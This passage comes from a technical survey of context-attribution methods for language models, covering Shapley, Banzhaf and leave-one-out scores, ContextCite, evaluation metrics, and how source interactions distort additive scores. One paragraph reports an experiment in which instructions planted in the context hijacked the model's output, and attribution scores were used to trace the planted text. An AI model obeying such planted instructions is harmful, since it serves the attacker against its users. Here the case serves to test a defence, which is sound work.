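The Banzhaf predictions include the intercept of −1.5, and the others start from 0. Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores all rank C first, so removing the top source can't distinguish between them. The Shapley and Banzhaf sums rank the subsets in the same order, so they get the same LDS, but the Banzhaf surrogate has the smaller error because it is the least-squares fit to these eight values. The equal split contains no information about the documents, yet it does as well as leave-one-out on LDS and RMSE. Counting the documents in a prompt predicts v fairly well, because a prompt with more documents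 is more likely to contain the two needed for the answer.

The remaining two tests require v for very many subsets, so they are practical only with few sources. One measures agreement with exact Shapley values, so it penalizes a method that estimates something else, such as Banzhaf values, even if the estimates are perfect.

The other test compares a method's top k sources with the set of k sources whose removal lowers v the most. Finding that set takes an exhaustive search, which for k = 5 and ten documents means trying 252 sets. The test doesn't favour any scoring rule in advance, but sometimes no ranking can pass it for every k. Suppose document X supplies a fact that adds 3 to v, and documents A and B both supply another fact that adds 4. For k = 1, removing X lowers v the most, because removing only A or only B leaves the other to supply the same fact. For k = 2, removing A and B lowers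 v by 4, while removing X and A lowers it by only 3. A ranking that starts with X can't have A and B as its top two. The test also counts a set that lowers v by 3.9 as wrong if another set of the same size lowers it by 4.

### ContextCite's evaluation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the top-k drop and LDS to evaluate ContextCite in 2024. They took up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, which asks questions about a Wikipedia article; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one short document; and CNN DailyMail, where the model summarizes a news article in up to three sentences. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They attributed each sentence of a response separately and averaged the results over these sentences, using k = 1, 3 and 5 for the top-k drop.

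ContextCite ran with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, against four baselines:

- leave-one-out scores
- attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers
- the size of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each source's tokens
- the similarity between a source and the generated sentence, according to a sentence-embedding model

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. Leave-one-out needs one call per sentence, or about 166 for an average TyDi QA article, which is about five times as many as ContextCite used. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. The results also held for Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test with 32 ablations on HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, for Llama-3-70B.

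Three of these baselines were not built to predict ablations, so it isn't surprising that they score lower on ablation tests. The comparison with leave-one-out is more informative, because leave-one-out scores are exact for the removal of one sentence but do worse when many sentences are removed together, as they are in LDS.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to prune the context. Llama-3-8B was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it checked them against only the top-scoring sources instead of the whole context. Generating a new answer from only those sources also improved accuracy on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The sources were selected by attributing the original answer, which could be wrong, but the researchers suggest that pruning can still help because the model sometimes finds the right passage and misreads it when there is distracting text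 around it. Both results show that the scores are useful, although a method that picked out relevant passages without measuring influence might give the same benefit.

In another experiment, researchers planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's response, so the planted text should get the top attribution score. On Llama-3-8B, it did in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did in 90% of cases for 20 handwritten attacks, and one of the misses was an attack that changed only a detail of the answer. Because the cause is known, this test doesn't need further ablations to check the attribution, but it is easy because a single source accounts for most of the response.

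### Ten documents with exact Shapley values

Nematov and colleagues used few enough sources to compute exact Shapley values. They tested 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one unrelated. The three models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The sampling methods were limited to 32, 64 or 100 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for the exact values.

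The first experiment measured agreement with exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP came closest, with ContextCite just behind. At 100 samples, both reached a Pearson correlation above 0.95 and a Kendall's tau above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of documents. A value of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80% of pairs, so with ten documents, nine of the 45 pairs are reversed.

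The two figures are compatible because a few large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation, while a swap between two nearly irrelevant documents lowers tau as much as any other swap. Nematov and colleagues describe the Pearson figure as a correlation between ranks, but for ten documents, an average rank correlation above 0.95 would require an average tau above 0.8, so the figure probably compares the scores themselves. Most methods picked the same most important document as the exact values in over 80% of cases. Estimates that take little compute are therefore far more reliable for finding the top document or two than for recovering the full order.

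The second experiment used the exhaustive search. The table below shows the share of each method's top k documents that belong to the most damaging set of k, for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. The last row shows what a random choice would score, which follows from the set-up.

| Method | Evaluations of v | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
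| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TMC-Shapley | 32 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Beta Shapley | 32 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The exact Shapley scores stay nearly flat as k grows, while a random choice scores higher. At k = 2 the Shapley values score 75% of the way from a random choice to a perfect one, but at k = 5 only 56%. Leave-one-out falls from 46% to 22%, so its top five documents are only slightly better than a random choice.

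Leave-one-out did much better on BioASQ than on Natural Questions. With Mistral-7B and k = 2, it scored 0.76 on BioASQ, compared with 0.74 for ContextCite with 32 samples and 0.77 for Kernel SHAP, while using a third as many samples as either. A likely reason is that the relevant documents repeat each other less in BioASQ, but the experiment didn't measure repetition. ContextCite scored higher than leave-one-out on BioASQ from k = 3 upwards.

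Some estimates scored higher than the exact Shapley values. For example, on Natural Questions with Llama and k = 2, ContextCite with 100 samples scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the exact values. With 100 questions, the standard error of each figure is probably around 0.03, so the difference may be chance. It could also be real, because the Shapley value averages over contexts of every size, and its top two documents are not necessarily the most damaging pair. Nematov and colleagues attribute the imperfect results to dependence between documents, and the case of X, A and B shows how this can happen even when the scores contain no estimation error.

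### Why the rankings of Kernel SHAP and ContextCite differ

ContextCite found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP in its own tests, especially with few ablations, while Kernel SHAP did slightly better in Nematov and colleagues' first experiment. The two evaluations measured different things under different conditions, so their results may not conflict about which regression is better.

The two studies differ first in how they graded Kernel SHAP and ContextCite. Nematov and colleagues graded both on closeness to Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP estimates, whereas ContextCite estimates Banzhaf values. The small gap they found between the methods suggests that Shapley and Banzhaf values were nearly proportional for these documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods by top-k drop, which doesn't depend on Shapley values.

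The number of sources also matters. With ten documents, a linear model has 11 parameters, and 32 samples are enough to fit them without assuming that most documents are irrelevant. Half of the documents were relevant, so ContextCite's penalty on nonzero weights helped little. With an article of 98 sentences, the regression has to identify the few relevant ones from the same number of samples.

Kernel SHAP's weights are poorly suited to finding which sentences matter. With 98 sentences, 45% of the total finite weight falls on subsets that keep or remove at most five. Suppose two sentences matter. A subset of five contains neither about 90% of the time, and a subset with five removed contains both equally often. Such ablations mostly duplicate the information from the empty and full prompts. If the method instead keeps each sentence with probability ½, all four combinations of the two sentences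 are equally likely, and every ablation helps distinguish their effects.

The exhaustive test on ten documents supports this account, because it doesn't use Shapley values as its standard. With 32 samples, Kernel SHAP was usually slightly ahead. With 100 samples on Natural Questions, ContextCite matched or beat Kernel SHAP for most combinations of model and k. For a handful of documents, then, the choice can depend on what the scores are meant to represent, with Kernel SHAP used if they are meant to be Shapley values. For a long article and few samples, ContextCite's sampling is the better choice.

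### What a high LDS leaves open

A method can get a high LDS just by finding a single dominant source. If every ablation that keeps this source gives the response a higher probability than every ablation that removes it, a method that finds it and scores all the others zero gets an LDS of about 0.87. If the method gives the others small random scores instead, the LDS is still about 0.75. With two dominant sources whose effects add, as in ContextCite's Antarctica example, the figures are 0.97 and 0.94. An LDS above 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the scores of the remaining sources are meaningful. Computing the correlation separately for ablations that keep the top source and ablations that remove it would reveal this.

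LDS can also miss the most important removal. If ten documents each contain the whole answer, only one ablation in 1,024 removes them all. Nearly every other ablation gives the response about the same probability, so LDS depends on how well the scores rank small fluctuations in probability.

The ablations for LDS usually keep each source with probability ½. ContextCite fits its surrogate to the same kind of ablation, so the test resembles its training objective. But a user who asks what would happen without one document is asking about a nearly full prompt. In the weather example, the Banzhaf scores have an LDS of 0.86, but they predict a fall of 1.5 from removing A from the full context, when the true fall is 0. Testing on prompts that lack only one or two sources would measure the accuracy this user needs.

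Trinh and colleagues argue that these tests generally favour methods that work the way the test does. LDS suits surrogates fitted to random ablations, and the top-1 drop suits leave-one-out. They report that the two measures rank methods similarly, but their own results include a clear exception, for Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA:

| Method | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 120.0 | 0.96 |
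| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 146.4 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 147.3 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 140.3 | 0.56 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS and the lowest top-5 drop. With Llama-3-8B on the same dataset, however, it has by far the highest top-5 drop, at 126.6 against 51.6 for AttriBoT, and its top-1 drop is also higher, at 64.2 against 38.9. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores at k = 1, so AttriBoT's approximation of them must have been poor in that run, unless the methods split the text differently. Either way, part of the gap comes from the implementation rather than the principle behind the method.

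A more basic problem is that deleting sentences can leave text unlike anything the model normally sees. A surrogate fitted to such text can predict the model's behaviour very well on other articles with sentences deleted, and neither LDS nor held-out error would show that the model behaves this way only on articles with deletions.

LDS can still serve as a warning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold out a few ablations and compute the LDS on them before trusting the scores for a particular response. If there are enough ablations, a low value is good evidence that the summed scores don't reliably predict the effects of ablation on that response. With only ten, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a moderate value could easily be due to chance.

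### Other standards of comparison

Attribution scores can also be graded against human labels. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear surrogate to random removals of passages and used its weights to rank ten passages per question, some correct and some noise. The rankings scored about 80% or more on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, on a measure where 100% is perfect. The value function v used the correct answer, regardless of what the model would have written, and the labels record which passages support that answer. The test therefore measures support for the correct answer more than influence on the model, and a method could do well on it while missing a passage that misled the model.

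Trinh and colleagues use the accuracy of the model's answers. They measure whether the top k passages are sufficient and whether they are necessary, each as a share of the accuracy that the full context adds:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with no context)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with no context)

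The questions were multiple-choice, on cybersecurity, with six passages each. For Qwen3-32B and k = 3, the passages TracLLM chose had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44, compared with 0.78 and 0.19 for ContextCite. Necessity stayed low even though removing three passages halves the context, presumably because the other three covered much of the same material. On a combination of the two measures, TracLLM came first in seven of the nine pairings of model and k, even though its LDS was well below ContextCite's on most of the other datasets.

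That reversal is weaker evidence against LDS than it looks, because the data changed along with the measure. The accuracy results come from the cybersecurity questions, and the LDS results from datasets such as TyDi QA and HotpotQA. The accuracy results may also rest on few questions. For Llama-3-8B, all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one-eighth after rounding, which suggests that the context raised the number of correct answers by only about eight. If so, a single question could shift a ratio by 0.125.

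Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same name for a measure, because they may attribute different quantities. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used a gradient-based method to attribute the same output token three times: by its logit (the model's raw score for the token before conversion to a probability), its log-probability and its probability. The three resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had pairwise rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest correlation, between log-probability and probability, presumably results from how the method combines gradients, because at any single point the two gradients differ only by a constant factor and would rank the tokens identically. The logit and the log-probability measure different things, because the log-probability also falls when a competing token becomes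 more likely.

Fidelity scores also depend on the unit of output being attributed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) tested how well methods attribute each token of an answer to the retrieved documents. ContextCite scored 0.38, about half the score of the methods that score every token separately, or less. But the test ran ContextCite once for the whole answer and applied the same scores to every token. ContextCite can attribute any part of a response from the same ablations, so the result reflects this setup more than a limit of linear surrogates.

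### Newer, larger and reasoning models

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the two main tests, top-5 drop and LDS, to somewhat newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each dataset. They hid sources with an attention mask, which makes the model ignore the tokens while leaving the text in place. The learned attention scores matched the reference surrogates, which used 32 to 256 ablations. This isn't independent evidence for the surrogates, because ablations were used both to train the attention method and to judge it.

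The same paper also tests a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its thoughts before it answers. The datasets were DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage, and a set of survey questions on global issues. The sources were parts of the model's thoughts, plus the context when there was one. The attention method again did about as well as the surrogates. Because the thoughts stay fixed while the method attributes the final answer, the test can't show which documents led the model to those thoughts.

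Trinh and colleagues provide the most recent figures for a larger model. ContextCite's LDS was lower on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B for all three datasets:

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| CNN DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.85 |

AttriBoT and TracLLM also scored lower on the larger model. The larger model may combine its sources in less additive ways, or it may answer more of the questions correctly without the context, which would leave smaller differences between ablations to predict. Two models from one family aren't enough to establish a trend, but results from 8-billion-parameter models may not carry over to much larger ones.

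None of these evaluations by top-k drop or LDS covers a frontier model of 2026. The largest model tested is Llama-3-70B, in the limited 2024 test, and the only evaluation that attributes answers to written-out reasoning used a model with 7 billion parameters. Liaw and colleagues, in a paper from late 2026, used a model with 1 billion. One obstacle is that both tests need the probability of a fixed response under many altered prompts, which is easy to obtain only from a model that researchers can run themselves.

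## When dependence between sources makes additive scores misleading

Summed scores predict every ablation exactly only if the sources don't interact. The Harsanyi dividends from the uniqueness proof show why, because they add up to v on every subset:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ d(T), summed over all non-empty T inside S

The dividend of a single source is the effect of including that source alone. The dividend of a larger set is an interaction, the part of the set's effect that its smaller subsets don't explain. If every interaction is zero, one score per source is enough to reproduce v on every subset, because v(S) is v(∅) plus the scores of the sources in S.

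The converse also holds. Suppose that adding scores wᵢ to v(∅) reproduces v for every set of sources. Then wᵢ must equal the dividend of source i, because the sum must be correct when i is the only source. The value of any pair is then v(∅) + wᵢ + wⱼ, so the pair's dividend is zero, and the same reasoning applies to every larger set.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove the corresponding result for ordinary machine-learning models. A generalized additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, and Shapley values recover those functions exactly. If the model also contains interactions, Shapley values include them in the scores of single features. In the weather example, document A's own dividend is 0, so its whole score of 1 comes from interactions.

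When sources don't interact, each source's Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are equal. If the scores differ by more than sampling error and any regression penalty can explain, the sources must interact. For example, Document C's three scores were 4, 4.5 and 6.

Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence. Suppose four documents are each worth 3 alone. Together, documents 1 and 2 are worth 9, as are 3 and 4. Documents 1 and 3 are worth only 3, as are 2 and 4. The remaining two pairs are worth 6 each, and there are no interactions beyond pairs. All three methods give every document a score of 3, so they predict that removing any two lowers v by 6. But removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 9, and removing 1 and 2 lowers it by 3.

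### The same scores from opposite structures

Suppose two prompts each include three documents whose total effect is 1. In the first, each document contains the whole answer, so any one of them suffices. In the second, each document supplies one piece of the answer, and the model needs all three.

| Score of each document | Any one suffices | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 |
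| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values follow from symmetry and efficiency. The Banzhaf values average a document's effect over the four subsets of the other two documents. That effect is nonzero for only one subset, which is the empty set if any one document suffices and the full pair if the model needs all three. Someone shortening the prompt could delete two documents in the first case and none in the second, but they couldn't tell from the Shapley or Banzhaf scores which case they had.

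This isn't a peculiarity of three documents. Every value function v has a mirror image (game theorists call it the dual game):

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

This is the loss from removing S from the full prompt. When source i joins S, v* rises by

v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i}))

which is i's marginal contribution under v to the set of all sources outside S other than i. So v and v* have the same list of marginal contributions, except that those for sets of size s move to sets of size n − 1 − s. The Shapley weights s!(n − s − 1)!/n! are equal for these two sizes, and the Banzhaf weights are equal for all sizes. Both kinds of score are therefore identical for v and v*, however accurately one computes them. The mirror image of "any one suffices" is "all are needed".

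In a mirror image of the weather example, C states outright that it is sunny in the capital of Suvsambil, while A names the capital and B reports the weather there. C alone is enough for the answer, as are A and B together. The Shapley values for A, B and C are still 1, 1 and 4, and the Banzhaf values are still 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. But removing C lowers v by 6 in the original example and by nothing here, so a score of 4 doesn't show whether the answer depends on C.

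Leave-one-out distinguishes these two prompts because it gives C a score of 6 in one and 0 in the other. But it can't distinguish three interchangeable documents from three irrelevant ones, because every document scores 0 in both cases.

The intercept of a linear surrogate gives one clue about dependence between sources. In the equal-weight fit, it is 0.5 if any one of the three documents suffices and −0.25 if all three are necessary, while the true value of the empty prompt, v(∅), is 0 in both cases. An intercept well above v(∅) suggests redundancy, and one well below it suggests synergy. But a single number for the whole prompt can hide some of the dependence. In the weather example, the intercept is −1.5, which reflects the synergy between C and the weather reports but doesn't show that A and B are copies.

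Kumar and colleagues make a related criticism of Shapley values for model features. If a model multiplies independent features that are each centred on zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, even when one is far larger than the rest. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as an equal split is about linear ones, for someone who wants to know which changes would move the prediction most. That seems right for a pure product, though many models are only mildly non-additive.

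Kumar and colleagues also take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. This has the same structure as the weather example, with temperature in the place of C. Lipton held that people prefer to cite the temperature because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit among all three conflicts with this preference. But a reader who wants to know where the model read about sunshine would still want A and B in the answer, so the preference for necessary causes doesn't suit every question about a prompt.

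The information that goes missing is easy to write down as logic. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for language-model agents that work together on a task. They list the smallest sets of agents that suffice for each part of the output, turn the list into a polynomial, and divide each term equally among its members. With a, b and c equal to 1 for a participant that is present and 0 otherwise, the two cases are:

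- any one suffices: a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc
- all three needed: abc

In the first polynomial, a's share is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, and in the second it is also 1/3. The polynomials are completely different, and only the division hides this. Jiang and colleagues also report workflows in which agents with small scores could have a large effect when they failed. A list of sufficient sets can be used to answer questions that the final scores can't, but their lists come from a language model's reading of one run and are only as reliable as that reading.

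### What the best linear fit leaves out

We can calculate the best fit a linear surrogate can achieve when documents are interchangeable or jointly necessary. Suppose the model needs all k documents, their total effect is 1, and an ablation keeps each document with probability ½.

1. v equals 1 with probability 2⁻ᵏ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).
2. The fitted weights are Banzhaf values. Each document matters for one of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ subsets of the others, so each weight is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.
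3. The indicator of a document's presence has variance 1/4, and the indicators are independent. The fitted values therefore have variance k · (1/4) · (1/2ᵏ⁻¹)² = k/4ᵏ.

Dividing the variance of the fit by the variance of v gives the share that the fit explains:

(k/4ᵏ) / [2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)] = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

The same formula holds if any one of the k documents suffices, because the weights and the variance of v are the same.

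| k | Weight of each document | Share of variance explained | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These are the highest values a linear surrogate can reach, so more ablations can't raise them. The error in the last column falls as the surrogate explains less of the variance. With ten interchangeable documents, it explains almost none, but its error is tiny because v hardly ever changes in a random ablation. A low error alone therefore doesn't show that the surrogate fits well.

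Other documents with additive effects raise the share. In the weather example the linear fit explains 73% of the variance, mostly because C matters so much. The losses it predicts for particular removals can still be far off:

| Removed | True loss | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

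For A and B together, the linear fit predicts a loss of 3, half the true loss of 6. Any additive scores will be off by at least 2 for A alone, B alone, or the two together. If the errors for A alone and B alone are both less than 2, both scores must be below 2, so their sum is below 4, more than 2 short of the joint loss.

### Copies dilute the credit

In the weather example, the prompt contains a necessary document and two copies of another. Suppose instead that there are k copies and the total effect is 1. In a random order, the necessary document gets the credit unless it arrives before all the copies, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1), so its Shapley value is k/(k + 1). The copies split the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

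| Copies | Necessary document | Each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

With k copies, the necessary document scores k² times as much as each copy, so with ten copies the ratio is 100 to 1. But the answer depends on the copied information just as much as on the necessary document, however many copies there are, so removing all the copies affects the answer exactly as much as removing the necessary document.

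Adding up the copies' scores afterwards doesn't fully correct the problem. With ten copies the sum is 0.09, whereas the document would have scored 0.50 without duplicates. Merging the copies into one source before the calculation, as Cluster Shapley does, restores the split of 0.50 each. The copies lose credit only when they depend on something else in the prompt. If they contain the whole answer and no other document is necessary, their scores add up to the full effect.

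### Sources that cancel each other

Suppose the rest of the prompt already makes "sunny" fairly likely, and v measures changes from that level. Document D reports sunshine. Document E could make "sunny" less likely either by forecasting rain or by stating that the report in D was an error.

| Added to the prompt | E forecasts rain | E retracts D |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | −3 | 0 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 |

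Shapley and Banzhaf scores are 3 for D and −3 for E in both columns. If E forecasts rain, these scores are the sources' true effects, which add. If E is a retraction, each score is an average that doesn't match the source's effect in any single prompt. Removing E from the full prompt raises v by 6, and removing D from it doesn't change v.

Even in the additive case, a summary that gives only the total makes the two documents look irrelevant, because their scores sum to zero.

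### Whether sources interact depends on the scale

An interaction is a departure from addition, and effects that add on one scale may not add on another. Suppose an answer has log-odds of −4 with no documents, and two documents each raise the log-odds by 3, to −1 with one document and 2 with both. The probability of the answer is then 0.02 with no documents, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both, so the first document added raises it by 0.25 and the second by 0.61.

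| Scale of v | Gain from each alone | Sum of the two | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | 2.70 | 5.41 | 3.89 |

So the documents are additive in log-odds, synergistic in probability, and partly redundant in log-probability, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The apparent interaction also depends on the starting point. If the log-odds begin at 0 instead of −4, each document alone raises the probability by 0.45 and both together raise it by only 0.50, so the documents look redundant.

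A claim that two sources interact therefore needs to specify the scale used to measure the output. If a judge's top grade is 1, two documents that each score 0.8 alone can't score 1.6 together, so the cap makes them look redundant.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the values in the same order. In the weather example, adding A raises v when C is the only other document but leaves v unchanged when B is also present. Rescaling can change the size of the first effect but can't make it zero, and the second effect stays zero. Exact copies are therefore redundant on every such scale, and documents that have no effect unless all are present are always synergistic. In practice, copies usually add a little to each other, so their redundancy is a matter of degree.

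### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general limit on what scores can reveal. Their theorems cover any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, meaning that its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the version of Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee introduced for model features, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

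Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and decides by a rule that uses only the attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over models, the rule's accuracy on models whose output rises and its accuracy on those whose output falls sum to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The same limit holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as being sensitive or insensitive to the feature, and they extend the result to groups of features.

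The proof depends on being able to change the model far from the input x. With a single feature and a single baseline, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose x is 0 and the baseline is 1. A model whose output rises as the feature goes from 0 to 0.2, then returns to its starting value at 1, scores 0 even though it is sensitive near x. A flat model gets the same score. Bending the function away from x can therefore produce any score for any local behaviour.

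This assumes that the feature can vary within a neighbourhood of x, that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to include the bent functions, as neural networks of moderate size are.

Scores can also mislead outside the worst case. For a family of simple polynomial models with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

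Sources in a prompt are a different kind of input, because a document is either present or absent and so has no neighbourhood. The paper claims an extension of its theorems only to discrete inputs with more than a few values. With one document, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing it. One of the paper's motivating examples also seems to fall outside the theorems. In a study of clinical trials, Shapley values near zero were taken to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect, but the theorems don't seem to cover this case because a criterion is either in force or not.

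With two or more documents, a short construction gives a similar result for Shapley values. Take any list of scores φ, pick a document i, and choose any number ℓ as the effect of removing it. Then pick another document j and set

- d({i}) = 2φᵢ − ℓ
- d({i, j}) = 2(ℓ − φᵢ)
- d({j}) = φⱼ − (ℓ − φᵢ)

with each remaining document's dividend equal to its own score and all other dividends zero. Document i's Shapley value is d({i}) plus half of d({i, j}), which is φᵢ, and removing it from the full prompt lowers v by d({i}) + d({i, j}) = ℓ. The other scores are also as required. Shapley values alone therefore put no limit on what happens when someone removes a particular document, so a value of zero is compatible with a large effect. This construction assumes that v could be anything, as the theorems assume a rich class of models, and a language model that reads ordinary documents may be much better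 behaved.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For continuous features this can take many evaluations. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to ten features takes roughly 20,000. Documents require far fewer. Once the value of the full prompt is known, one ablation is enough to learn what happens without C, or without both A and B.

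### When an additive summary is good enough

Hardly any prompt will meet the condition for exact additivity. Chen and colleagues, who favour Shapley values, write that sentences in natural language "rarely contribute value independently". In practice, the size of the interactions relative to the separate effects is what matters.

Sparsity helps because irrelevant sources can't interact. If one sentence matters, v is exactly additive. If two matter, only one interaction is possible, and if six matter, 57 are, however long the document is. This is the best argument for linear surrogates on articles that state each fact once, such as the Antarctica example, where the effects of the two main sentences nearly added up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the approximation to fail when many sources contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are missing.

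The same researchers also tested single words as sources on the reading-comprehension dataset DROP. ContextCite still matched or beat its baselines, but its LDS was lower than with sentences as sources. They suggest two reasons: a statement may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an additive summary is less reliable when the context is split more finely.

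*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) assumes that no set of more than k players interacts. With k = 2, ten documents need 55 numbers instead of 1,023. The paper defends the assumption by citing Bordt and von Luxburg for the claim that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. But one of Bordt and von Luxburg's examples, a random forest that predicts income, relies on very high orders of interaction. Neither paper studied prompts, so we need experiments with redundant and synergistic documents to test whether the assumption holds there.

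One can measure how far a particular response departs from additivity. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes an exact measure, the Shapley residual, but describes it as requiring too much computation for outputs as large as a language model's vocabulary. Attributing a fixed response requires only one number per subset, so an exact check is possible for ten documents. For longer contexts, the practical substitute is the few held-out ablations that Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend.

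Random held-out ablations detect some kinds of dependence much better than others. If each ablation keeps each source independently with probability ½, the chance that at least one of ten ablations removes both copies of a duplicated source is 94%. With five copies, the chance that at least one removes them all is only 27%. A dominant source can also hide the dependence. Suppose one document adds 20 to v, and another, which appears twice, adds 6 whether one or both copies are present. The linear fit explains 98% of the variance, yet it predicts a loss of 3 from removing one copy, when the true loss is 0 while the other remains.

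A few chosen ablations can fill these gaps in additive scores. One can test for redundancy directly by removing all the passages that look like copies of each other, then removing each one separately. This test also covers passages whose scores are near zero. Keeping only the top-scoring sources tests whether they suffice.

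## Experiments with redundant, complementary and synergistic documents

The calculations so far used idealized value functions, in which a copy adds nothing and a document without its partner is worth zero. Real models don't match these values exactly. The most direct test of how the scores behave on a real model is a third experiment by Nematov and colleagues, who invented Suvsambil for this purpose.

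### Sixty questions about invented facts

Nematov and colleagues wrote 20 questions for each of three relations between documents, using ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and checked the results by hand. Every question came with ten documents, of which two were relevant. They print one example for each relation in their results:

| Relation | Question | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | What is the traditional greeting in Blimpton? | People touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you" | The same, in other words |
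| Complementarity | What two functions does the Dream-Weaver's Loom perform? | It turns visions from sleep into tapestries | It embeds memories in the fabric |
| Synergy | What does the most popular actor on Aethelon earn? | Lyra Vael is the most popular actor | Lyra Vael earns about 50 million Credits per project |

The two relevant documents came first in the prompt, followed by the eight irrelevant ones. Mistral-7B answered each question twice, the second time with A and B swapped. The researchers then scored the documents with exact Shapley values, leave-one-out and four sampling methods, including Kernel SHAP and ContextCite.

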